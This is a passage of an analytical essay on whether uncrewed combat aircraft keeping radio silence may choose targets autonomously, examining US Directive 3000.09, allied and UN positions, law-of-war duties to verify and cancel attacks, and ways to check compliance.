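Next, staff estimate how many civilians the attack might kill or injure. They work out how far the blast and fragments will reach, and who is likely to be within that distance at the planned hour. A factory with 200 workers by day may have two guards at night, so planners can reduce the expected harm by attacking at night. They can't properly estimate the harm from attacking a mobile launcher until they know where it has stopped, because it may park in a wood or beside a school. In a June letter about the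 Pentagon's rules, Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had dedicated staff for analysing civilian harm.

Planners use the estimate to choose the weapon. Against a building, they can set a delayed fuse so that the bomb explodes inside and the walls absorb some of the blast. For an aircraft hunting a launcher, they must choose the bombs before take-off, without knowing what will be next to the target.

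Finally, a commander approves the attack. For a building, the approval can name one structure, one weapon and one time. For a launcher, the commander may have to approve a description, such as any launcher of a certain type inside a certain patch of desert before 4 a.m. Protecting civilians then depends largely on the limits on area, time and target type, but these limits also make success less likely. If the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in those 5,000 square kilometres, a 20 by 20 km box has an 8% chance of containing it.

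### Human judgment in Directive 3000.09

US rules treat the two approvals very differently. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous, rather than autonomous, if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a particular model of tank. An aircraft sent to bomb one approved building is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any launcher of a certain type is autonomous, even if a commander set the search area and time limit.

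In a middle case, an operator selects one launcher and the weapon has to find it again. The directive allows this for homing missiles if procedures maximise the chance that the missile's seeker, once it switches on, will detect only the selected target. That may be realistic a few minutes after the last sighting, but probably not after an hour with several similar launchers in the area.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 version for leaving this unclear. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says the directive keeps a human operator in the loop. That is true of semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive also permits autonomous ones.

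Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. At the first review, the officials must verify that the design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The corresponding passage in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) doesn't mention planning. The 2023 wording is good evidence that the Pentagon accepts planning as a stage at which people exercise judgment, but it also mentions employment, so planning alone may not be enough.

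The 2023 version added an exemption from the senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend an uncrewed vehicle against equipment rather than people. The operator must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, so an aircraft that shoots back in radio silence hardly fits the exemption.

### The missing sentence on lost communications

The 2012 directive required designers to make sure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and engage targets that no authorised operator had selected beforehand. A planned attack could go ahead without a link, but the software could not choose a different target if the link was lost.

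A weapon that broke the rule could still go through the senior review, so this was not a complete ban. The sentence doesn't appear in the 2023 version.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could intervene | A "human operator" | An "operator", defined as a person |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost communications | Explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No separate rule |
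| Judgment checked before development | "In the use of force" | Adds "planning and employment processes" |
| Autonomous defence of uncrewed vehicles | Senior review | Exempt if supervised and aimed at equipment |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | Waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate duty to do legal reviews remains |

The Pentagon may have deleted the sentence only to tidy the directive. Lawfare describes the 2023 update as an attempt to clear up confusion about a directive that some Pentagon leaders had treated as a barrier to autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, calls it the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Under the 2023 definitions, an aircraft that starts choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it still needs the senior review. But an engineer could turn the old sentence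 directly into a line of software and a test, which is much harder to do with "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Whether radio silence ordered by one's own side counts as "degraded or lost communications" is open to argument, but the better reading is that it does. The rule was meant to stop an aircraft from choosing its own targets when no operator could do so, and that danger is the same whoever ended the contact. Excluding ordered silence would also let a commander free the software to choose targets by ordering the radios off, which the drafters can hardly have intended. "In the event of" does suggest a mishap, and a commander who orders silence has not lost anything, but a link that carries orders in only one direction is degraded in the ordinary sense of the word.

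The 2023 text leads to much the same result in a different way. It lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, but defines failure as a loss of *intended* functionality, so a planned silence isn't a failure. The definitions and the limits on time and area apply whether or not the link is working. A silent aircraft may attack the building that people selected, but if it is meant to attack a launcher that nobody selected, it needs senior approval as an autonomous weapon, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode.

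### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and then review it every year. In July, Tan described the update as still pending. No public version seems to have appeared since, though the Pentagon could have issued the update quietly.

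The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable and doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. People can correct a silent aircraft with a working receiver but can't monitor it, so the aircraft meets only half of that definition. If the new directive adopts the definition without an exception for emissions control, it could be stricter on this point than the 2023 text. It could also be looser elsewhere. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports an earlier order that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its existing restraints.

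Congress may settle part of this. A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill also calls for human judgment but, as NOTUS points out, does not explain what that would involve, so it would leave the question of planning open.

### Britain, France, the Red Cross and the United Nations

British policy comes closest to accepting planning as a form of control. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits. The second method is compatible with radio silence.

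In 2021, France's Defence Ethics Committee defined the weapons it opposed as those that can both change their own rules for engaging targets beyond a set framework and act without any assessment of the situation by human command. An aircraft that follows fixed rules falls outside this definition, however long it maintains radio silence. The definition doesn't limit how old the commander's assessment may be.

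The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed tighter limits in the same year. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, for a limited time and in a limited area, where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. These limits are aimed at weapons that pick targets from a general description, so they would apply to the launcher hunt but not to the bombing of one chosen building. In the launcher hunt, a one-way recall would let people switch the weapon off but not supervise it.

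The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and organisations want autonomous weapons regulated or banned. Governments are negotiating the issue under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 their expert group agreed on measures that include limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Later drafts also called for context-appropriate human judgement and control. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Because the talks work by consensus, they favour phrases such as "context-appropriate", which a government can read as either allowing or forbidding an attack under radio silence.

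### The case for planning as control

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studies military targeting, argues that debates about autonomous weapons put too much weight on the person who releases the weapon. Her paper *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes control as spread across an organisation, with analysts, lawyers, weapons specialists and commanders each contributing to a decision before the aircraft takes off. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, by Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer, also describes humans exercising judgment at several key points. It is about the Army's targeting cycle of "decide, detect, deliver, assess", in which the decision comes before the search.

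Past strikes by crewed aircraft support Ekelhof's view. In the strikes on Dora Farms and the Chinese embassy, the crews could not tell that the intelligence was wrong, so keeping a person at the point of release added little. Planners also have more time than a commander who gets one picture and a minute to study it, and they can ask for a second opinion.

But if many people share the decision, nobody may really have made it. The analyst confirms that the building is the right one, the lawyer relies on the analyst, and the commander relies on both. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for "meaningful human control" in the US military. To meet a standard like that, planning needs at least one person who understands the whole attack, including what the aircraft will do if the scene has changed.

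The argument also depends on people doing the planning. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that gives AI a larger role in designating targets. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

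Suppose software proposes the targets, estimates the civilian harm and chooses the weapons, and an officer approves 80 attacks in an hour. The officer has 45 seconds for each, less than the minute the commander had in the earlier example of a request from near the target. In that case, the only benefit of making the decision before take-off is radio silence.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it largely misses this problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee wants to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. If air forces rely on planning as their main form of human control, one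 of these changes is needed. Otherwise, the strictest review would apply to the aircraft and not to the software that chose its target.

### The duties to verify and to cancel

The law of war imposes duties on those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This supports Ekelhof, since the duty explicitly applies to planners. Britain and France are parties to the protocol. The United States isn't, although its law-of-war manual recognises similar precautions.

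The same article requires armed forces to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It doesn't specify to whom this must become apparent. In a crewed bomber, the pilot is an obvious candidate, but the camera on an uncrewed aircraft observing radio silence may record a fact that no human will learn until the aircraft lands.

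On a literal reading, nobody breaks the duty in that case, because nothing became apparent to anyone. That reading would reward a force for keeping itself ignorant. It makes more sense to read the two duties together, so that planners who know they won't be able to react must either give the aircraft a way to react for them or choose targets whose surroundings are unlikely to change.

Much then depends on what "feasible" means. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the word means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The risk of losing the aircraft is a military consideration, so a commander could argue that sending a picture wasn't feasible.

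The comparison with cruise missiles is also weaker here. An old Tomahawk could not detect a crowd at its target, so checking for one during the flight was not feasible. An uncrewed aircraft with a good camera can check without transmitting, so a force that programmes it to ignore the images has less excuse than the crew that launched the missile.

### A bus beside the radar

Suppose planners approve a 3 a.m. attack on a fixed radar site. A road runs 60 metres from the antenna, but it is normally empty at night, so they expect no civilian casualties. They choose a 250-pound (113 kg) bomb and a ten-minute window. The aircraft goes silent at 2:20. At 2:50 a bus with 30 passengers breaks down beside the fence.

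An aircraft that works like a cruise missile bombs the coordinates it was given. Adding a camera that compares the scene with a stored picture of the radar doesn't protect the passengers, because the software correctly verifies that the radar is where it should be but doesn't detect them.

Planners could tell the aircraft to hold fire if anything large near the radar differs from the stored picture. That would save the passengers, but it would also let the enemy protect the radar by parking an empty lorry there each night. A rule to hold fire only for buses and people is harder to exploit this way, but it requires software that can recognise a bus by its heat, perhaps when it is parked under trees with its engine off. A one-way recall would help only if somebody learned of the bus from another source.

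The bus doesn't stop the radar from being a lawful target, but it changes the balance between the military advantage and the expected civilian harm, which planners had put at zero. If the radar is about to guide missiles at forty crewed aircraft, a commander might attack anyway. If those aircraft aren't due for an hour, the obvious answer is to wait for the bus to leave. Planners could write some of this down beforehand, for example by ordering the uncrewed aircraft to circle until the end of its window and then go home. That would be a human decision about the bus, even though it was made before anyone knew the bus was there, but this approach works only for situations that somebody anticipated.

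The value of a last look depends on how long such surprises usually last. Suppose a vehicle stops beside the site about once every ten hours, at unpredictable times, and stays for five minutes. Without a look, the chance that one is there when the bomb lands is about 0.8%. If the aircraft's camera shows an empty road one minute before impact, the chance falls to about 0.17%, because a vehicle would have to arrive within that minute. A picture taken more than five minutes before impact doesn't help, because any vehicle in it would have left by then.

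Planners can check for a tent camp or a new clinic before the aircraft goes silent, because these stay for days. Only the aircraft can check for a bus that arrives after that. But if a bomb takes 40 seconds to fall and nobody can steer it away, no check can protect a bus that pulls up 30 seconds before impact, even if the aircraft has a crew.

If the aircraft bombs the radar, its recording will show the bus once the aircraft has returned. Investigators can then ask who wrote and tested the rule for vehicles beside the target, or who approved the attack if there was no such rule. Old cruise missiles left no such recording, so the planners of a silent attack may be easier to hold to account than the people who launched those missiles, even though neither group could have stopped the attack once it was under way.

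## Whether chosen silence justifies weapon autonomy as enemy jamming might

Planning before take-off works for bridges and bunkers. It doesn't work for a missile launcher that drives out of a wood after the aircraft has gone silent, and this is the usual example when people argue that a stealthy uncrewed aircraft has to choose its own targets. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. The air force needs to fly the mission.
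2. If the aircraft transmits, the enemy will probably shoot it down.
3. Nobody can approve the target before take-off, because nobody knows where it will be.
4. So the aircraft must decide for itself whether to attack.

Few writers argue in full that chosen silence justifies autonomy, and those who defend autonomy more often start from jamming or speed. Mind Matters, a news site about artificial intelligence, comes close when it warns that an enemy can use control signals to find and destroy both a weapon and its control centre. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, lists the risk that a link "may reveal the system's location" among the reasons for wanting autonomy. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous drones to be "stealthier due to radio silence". Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both want such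 weapons banned, so they are describing the attraction of silence rather than recommending it.

### Need and risk

The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* argues that armed forces will require autonomous systems to survive and win. That could be true of an air force as a whole but not of every mission. The need to attack a launcher is obvious if it is about to fire at a city. But if it is one of sixty and no friendly aircraft will fly near it before Thursday, destroying it tonight is useful but not necessary.

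Whether transmitting would lose the aircraft depends on what it transmits. In War on the Rocks' *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*, Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, agrees that detectable signals would give away a stealthy aircraft's position but denies that communication is "all-or-nothing". His example is a grainy, 12-kilobyte frame from the video of an F-15 strike, which he thinks would let a trained operator tell a tank or mobile launcher from a bus. A 15-kilobyte frame clearly shows a church.

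Scharre says that a 56K modem from the 1990s could send two 12-kilobyte frames a second, but he seems to have confused bytes with bits. Each frame is 96 kilobits and would take about 1.7 seconds. His point still holds, because an operator can approve or refuse an attack from one frame. At 1 Mbit/s, the frame takes about a tenth of a second, about an eighth of the time needed for the 100-kilobyte picture in the earlier examples.

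Designers have planned for links this slow. In *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* (2018), Scharre told C4ISRNET that DARPA's CODE programme, for drones that work together where remote control fails, told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a commander. At that rate, the same frame would take just under two seconds to send.

No published flight test has included a listener trying to detect a snapshot, so it is unproven that an aircraft could send one safely. But a commander needs to know the risk of sending one snapshot, not the risk of streaming video. In an invented example, an aircraft has a 5% chance of being shot down if it stays silent, 8% if it sends one snapshot and 40% if it streams video. The argument for staying silent would then rule out video but not the snapshot.

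### The target and the decision

Nobody can approve a pop-up target in advance unless another sensor has already found it. But a commander who sends an aircraft to search a valley with no list of targets has made advance approval impossible, and can't then treat the lack of approval as bad luck.

If the mission is needed, the radio is too dangerous to use, and the target is unknown, then no person outside the aircraft can decide whether to attack. These conditions don't by themselves justify letting the aircraft decide, because it could still go home. Letting it attack also assumes that its software can decide well enough.

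*Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 article by four US Air Force officers, describes cockpit displays that show friendly aircraft as enemies, enemies as friends, and tracks where no aircraft exists. A pilot who realises that the picture makes no sense can look for more information or try something else, but the officers doubt that AI can do this reliably. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials, software beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, but it had perfect information about its opponent's position, speed and direction. A silent aircraft would have much less information, particularly with its radar off.

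The officers consider these limits nearly insurmountable. They base this forecast partly on the slow progress of self-driving cars, and AI has improved quickly since they wrote, so the forecast deserves less weight than their account of sensor errors.

The air power analyst Justin Bronk is more optimistic in a chapter of SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019). He argues that destroying active missile radars or combat aircraft in a major war doesn't require "subtle judgements" about civilian harm. To show that the technology works, he says that X-45As attacked missile sites in 2005 under preprogrammed rules. However, those attacks were simulated, and a pilot on the ground authorised them.

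*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also defends autonomous weapons, arguing that critics define them too broadly and misunderstand the legal duty to distinguish military targets from civilians. A working missile radar is hard to mistake for anything else, but software that recognises it perfectly may still fail to detect a bus parked beside it.

### How silence differs from jamming

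In the same SIPRI chapter, Bronk argues that uncrewed combat aircraft must be autonomous weapons "almost by logical necessity", because in a major war an enemy would probably jam their links at least some of the time and might destroy the satellites that carry them. He does not base this argument on the wish to stay hidden. Could a commander who orders radio silence still use it?

Jamming is foreseeable, so the objection that a commander who orders silence chose to lose contact, knowing what would follow, also applies to a commander who sends an aircraft past a known jammer. That commander has arranged to lose contact too, and Bronk assumes that planners expect this. If jamming is 90% likely and the silence is certain, what the two commanders could foresee differs little.

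Stealth is also not the only reason a force might choose to cut its own control link. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that an enemy could jam or hack the link, and that one response might be to protect the weapon by "severing it". They are discussing vulnerable links in general, and don't present this as a way to avoid detection.

A more important difference is that a silent aircraft can still transmit, and its signal will probably get through. The usual reply is that transmitting isn't a real option if it means losing the aircraft, which is fair if the risk is that high. With the invented figures above, sending a snapshot adds three percentage points to the risk of loss, which many commanders could accept. If it added 80 points, they would do better to bring the aircraft home.

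An aircraft can return to base without attacking whether it is being jammed or has been ordered to stay silent. Either condition explains why nobody can approve an attack, but the reason to attack without approval has to come from what the launcher will do if it survives. Jamming is therefore a weaker justification for autonomy than it seems, and comparing ordered silence to jamming does little to help a commander justify autonomy.

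An aircraft keeping radio silence can usually still receive signals, so a rule could require it to keep receiving fresh permission until it attacks. A jammed aircraft might be unable to meet that condition.

The commander remains responsible in both cases. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* and The Cipher Brief both treat the use of an autonomous system as the use of a weapon, for which its commander answers. Responsibility for the loss of contact is easier to establish with radio silence, though, because somebody ordered it at a particular time. This partly answers the worry, reported by Altmann and Sauer, that no one would be legally accountable for civilian deaths because nobody can court-martial a machine.

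The law of war also makes it hard to justify weapon autonomy by radio silence. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the duty to verify targets remains when an enemy disables satellites, sensors or communications, although the loss changes what verification is feasible. If so, the duty should also remain when a commander chooses to turn off the radio.

### Losing a machine instead of a pilot

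An F-117 pilot who broke radio silence over Baghdad could have been killed. If an uncrewed aircraft transmits and the enemy shoots it down, nobody on its own side dies unless the loss endangers someone else. That makes it much harder to claim that the uncrewed aircraft had to stay silent.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft costs $30 million, and sending a snapshot for people to check raises the chance of losing it on each attack from 5% to 8%. Suppose also that in every 50 attacks, these checks stop one wrong attack that would have killed ten civilians. Over 50 attacks, sending snapshots would save ten lives and lead to the loss of one and a half more aircraft on average, at a cost of $45 million. With a pilot on board each aircraft, the same policy would mean one or two more pilots shot down.

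A commander might reasonably hesitate to expose pilots to that risk. For an uncrewed aircraft, the question is whether $4.5 million is too much to pay to save a civilian's life. If each snapshot raised the chance of loss to 85%, saving each life would cost $120 million, and losing 40 aircraft might leave the air force unable to fight.

The easier uncrewed aircraft are to replace, the weaker the case for letting them choose targets in order to save them. This is a problem for advocates who also promote the aircraft as replaceable. Bronk's SIPRI chapter presents replaceability as an advantage because factories can build more aircraft at reasonably short notice, while training a combat pilot takes years. A 2022 Breaking Defense article suggests that some may be so cheap that losing one is "fine". The argument that radio silence justifies autonomy is strongest for a small number of expensive,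 stealthy aircraft.

But losing the uncrewed aircraft may also mean losing the mission, and the launcher may then kill people in other aircraft. If 40 crewed aircraft are about to pass and the launcher has a 2% chance of destroying each one, leaving it alone would mean losing 0.8 aircraft on average. The crews' lives are a much stronger reason to attack than the price of the uncrewed aircraft, as long as the crews can't wait or take another route.

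Radio silence may also protect the person in control, since sensors can locate a drone's control console, as the Hoover Institution notes. A fighter pilot controlling an uncrewed aircraft could avoid transmitting a reply towards the enemy by relaying the aircraft's picture to someone in a safer place, who would send the reply instead. This would take longer and require a second link.

Commanders can also be too ready to call a mission necessary when no crew is at risk. Altmann and Sauer argue that uncrewed systems lower the political risk of using force, particularly in democracies, and cite war games that support this. Bronk asks whether shootdowns of uncrewed aircraft might be slightly less likely to escalate a conflict but more likely to happen. If the commander would not have sent a crewed aircraft instead, the mission was probably less necessary than the argument for autonomy under radio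 silence assumes.

This objection differs from an older complaint about fighting at a distance. Anderson and Waxman recall that people once condemned submarines and military aircraft as unfair or cowardly because they reduced the risk to the side using them. They reply, correctly, that the law doesn't require equal risk. But a force that has removed its pilots from danger can't justify its choices by citing a risk to them.

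### The submarine comparison

Submarines are the best-known example of a force that chooses silence. They have done so for decades without letting a computer choose their targets, because the captain is on board with the crew and can study a contact, wait, and decide whether to fire.

This shows that long periods of radio silence are compatible with human control, but only if a person is aboard. It is therefore a better precedent for a crewed stealth bomber than for an uncrewed aircraft. An uncrewed aircraft is more like a homing torpedo, which steers itself after launch towards a ship that someone on the submarine chose.

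Submarines also have more time. In 80 seconds, a submarine moving at 5 metres a second covers 400 metres, while an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 20 km. A submarine captain who needs advice from headquarters can often move away and transmit later, but an aircraft might have to leave the area to do so, and might run low on fuel before it could return.

If a submarine reveals its position, more than a hundred people may die. Its captain therefore has a stronger reason to stay silent than the commander of an uncrewed aircraft, but can do so without an autonomous weapon.

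Britain has a plan in case its nuclear-armed submarines permanently lose contact. Each carries a letter from the prime minister with instructions for the commander if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister makes this decision in advance, but a person still has to work out whether the government has been destroyed. An uncrewed aircraft with stored instructions has nobody on board to make such a judgment.

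### The commander's alternatives

To show that an autonomous attack was necessary, a commander would have to rule out the other options.

| Alternative | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only pre-planned targets | Mobile launchers may survive | The threat appears after contact ends |
| Send a crewed aircraft | Puts a crew at risk | No crew is available, or the defences are too dangerous |
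| Put a controller nearby | May expose the controller's aircraft | No crewed aircraft can get close enough |
| Don't attack | The target stays in action | Waiting would cause serious harm |

A nearby controller is the most promising alternative for pop-up targets. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes a DARPA plan in which a person may select the targets while the drone handles the details of manoeuvre. Scharre describes another DARPA project, SoSITE, in which small, expendable aircraft find and track targets and send snapshots to pilots for approval. Both designs still depend on a link that the enemy doesn't notice, but the link can be short.

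Browne and colleagues warn that keeping uncrewed aircraft close to crewed ones doesn't solve the problem of perception. They are right that a pilot can't correct a false track without better information, but the pilot can refuse to fire at it and may have a second sensor pointed at the same place.

Sending a crewed aircraft lets someone on the scene make the decision, but puts that person at some risk. Bronk considers human understanding essential in complex situations short of major war, and sees strong arguments for keeping pilots in nuclear missions. It can also be right not to attack. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, accepted that an armed aircraft would return home by default if it lost contact.

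The alternatives could all fail at once, for example if a launcher appeared deep inside enemy territory, where only one silent aircraft could detect it, minutes before it could fire at aircraft that can't turn back. The case for letting the silent aircraft decide is strongest if no civilians are nearby. Anderson and Waxman similarly consider autonomous weapons in general less problematic against other machines or where few civilians are present. A warship far out at sea would meet both conditions better than a launcher near a village.

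### Positions in the wider debate

Most of those who have shaped the debate have written about lost communications, speed or human control in general, so their views don't apply directly to radio silence. Scharre's War on the Rocks article is the clearest exception, because it deals with detection as well as jamming. He would keep people in charge of targets by using stealthy links and small pictures.

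In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre writes that autonomy is not "inherently illegal or unethical" but that people must keep control of war fought at machine speed. The essay is about speed and the reliability of AI and doesn't support an exception for chosen radio silence.

In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, Anderson and Waxman (2017) expect full autonomy to remain rare except where a "special need" justifies it. The main need they name is the faster tempo of combat. A stealth pilot's need for silence might also qualify, but that would extend their argument. They oppose a complete ban and want states to apply the existing law of war to each weapon.

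Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. According to Anderson and Waxman, the report's definition includes weapons that a person can override in principle, if supervision is too limited to work in practice. A silent aircraft that chooses its own targets would probably meet that definition even if it could receive a stop order, because its supervisor wouldn't know when to send one. The legal scholar Schmitt, who says he generally agrees with the organisation on key issues, disputes its position that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards.

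The British group Article 36 introduced the idea of "meaningful human control" in 2013. According to Sauer, an operator needs enough information about the target, enough control over the weapon, and the ability to assess its effects. Pressing a button when prompted by a computer is not enough. When a silent aircraft finds a launcher that nobody else has seen, the operator has no information about that target. An attack on the launcher would therefore fail this test whether the aircraft was out of contact by choice or because of jamming.

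Altmann and Sauer also favour a ban, mainly because they fear an arms race and fast, unplanned escalation between autonomous systems. They mention that silence aids stealth but consider removing communication delays "much more" important. They add that relayed line-of-sight links can already provide control without necessarily revealing a weapon's location, which weakens the case for operating without a link.

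The Lieber Institute makes a different objection to the human-approval requirement. It argues that a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is "worse than none at all", because people who approve a machine's targets in seconds aren't really exercising judgment. This is a good criticism of hurried approval, but it goes too far when applied to approval that depends on a link. If a human can approve or refuse strikes on nine missions out of ten, those checks are still worth having, provided that the aircraft holds fire on the tenth.

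The Lieber Institute also quotes a British armed forces minister who said there "must be a human in the loop" but that it must be possible to remove the human "when required". An exception for radio silence would have the same weakness unless it specified who decides that silence is required and how others could check that decision.

### Checking the claim afterwards

Suppose a treaty banned aircraft from choosing their own targets except when radio silence was necessary. A silent aircraft then destroys a launcher and kills a family in a nearby house. Its government says that transmitting would have led to the aircraft's loss. To test that claim, inspectors would need to know how strong a signal the aircraft's antennas leaked, how sensitive the enemy's receivers were, and where those receivers stood. The aircraft's government would have to reveal the first of these secrets, and the enemy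 would have to reveal the other two.

Even with all three, inspectors could only estimate the chance that the enemy would have detected the signal, because the aircraft never sent it. They would also have to decide how great a risk makes silence "necessary", and whether it matters that no crew was on board.

Jamming is easier to check than chosen silence, at least in part, because a jammer transmits. Other receivers in the area may record the signal, and satellites can sometimes locate its source. The evidence won't be perfect, since a narrow beam may affect only one aircraft and a government could exaggerate the jamming's effect. Still, an exception for jamming would be easier to enforce than one for silence, even if the two were morally equivalent.

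Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may be little more than a checkbox on a screen, so a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical. States wouldn't let foreigners inspect the software, and if they did, they could change it back within minutes of the inspection.

They propose a digital "glass box" instead, which would keep a secure record of all sensor and control data exchanged between a weapon and its operators. If other states suspected a violation, they could ask for the relevant records, and the government would give these to an international body in encrypted form. This could work well for an aircraft in constant contact, because the record would show what the operator saw and when they approved the attack.

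A silent aircraft's record of outgoing data would be empty whether the silence was essential or merely convenient. The box would also need to store the aircraft's sensor images, the targets that people had approved, the software's settings, and the order to stop transmitting. If the enemy shot the aircraft down, the box might burn or be captured.

A rule that ignored the reason for silence would be easier to check. It could allow a silent aircraft to attack only targets that people had selected before contact ended. A government could put its approved targets in a file before take-off and give an international body a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After a disputed attack, the government could show the file to inspectors, who could confirm that the target was in it.

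The government would have to submit a code every day, whether or not it planned an attack, so that submitting one wouldn't warn the enemy. It could also cheat by listing every building in a city. Inspectors could detect that once they saw the file, but they couldn't tell from a short, plausible list how carefully anyone had checked the targets.

A government could use the broader exception in its own rules and let inspectors with security clearance see the secret figures on its antennas and the enemy's receivers. The inspectors could then compare the estimated risk of a transmission with the commander's stated reason for silence. Other governments would have to take the inspectors' findings on trust.
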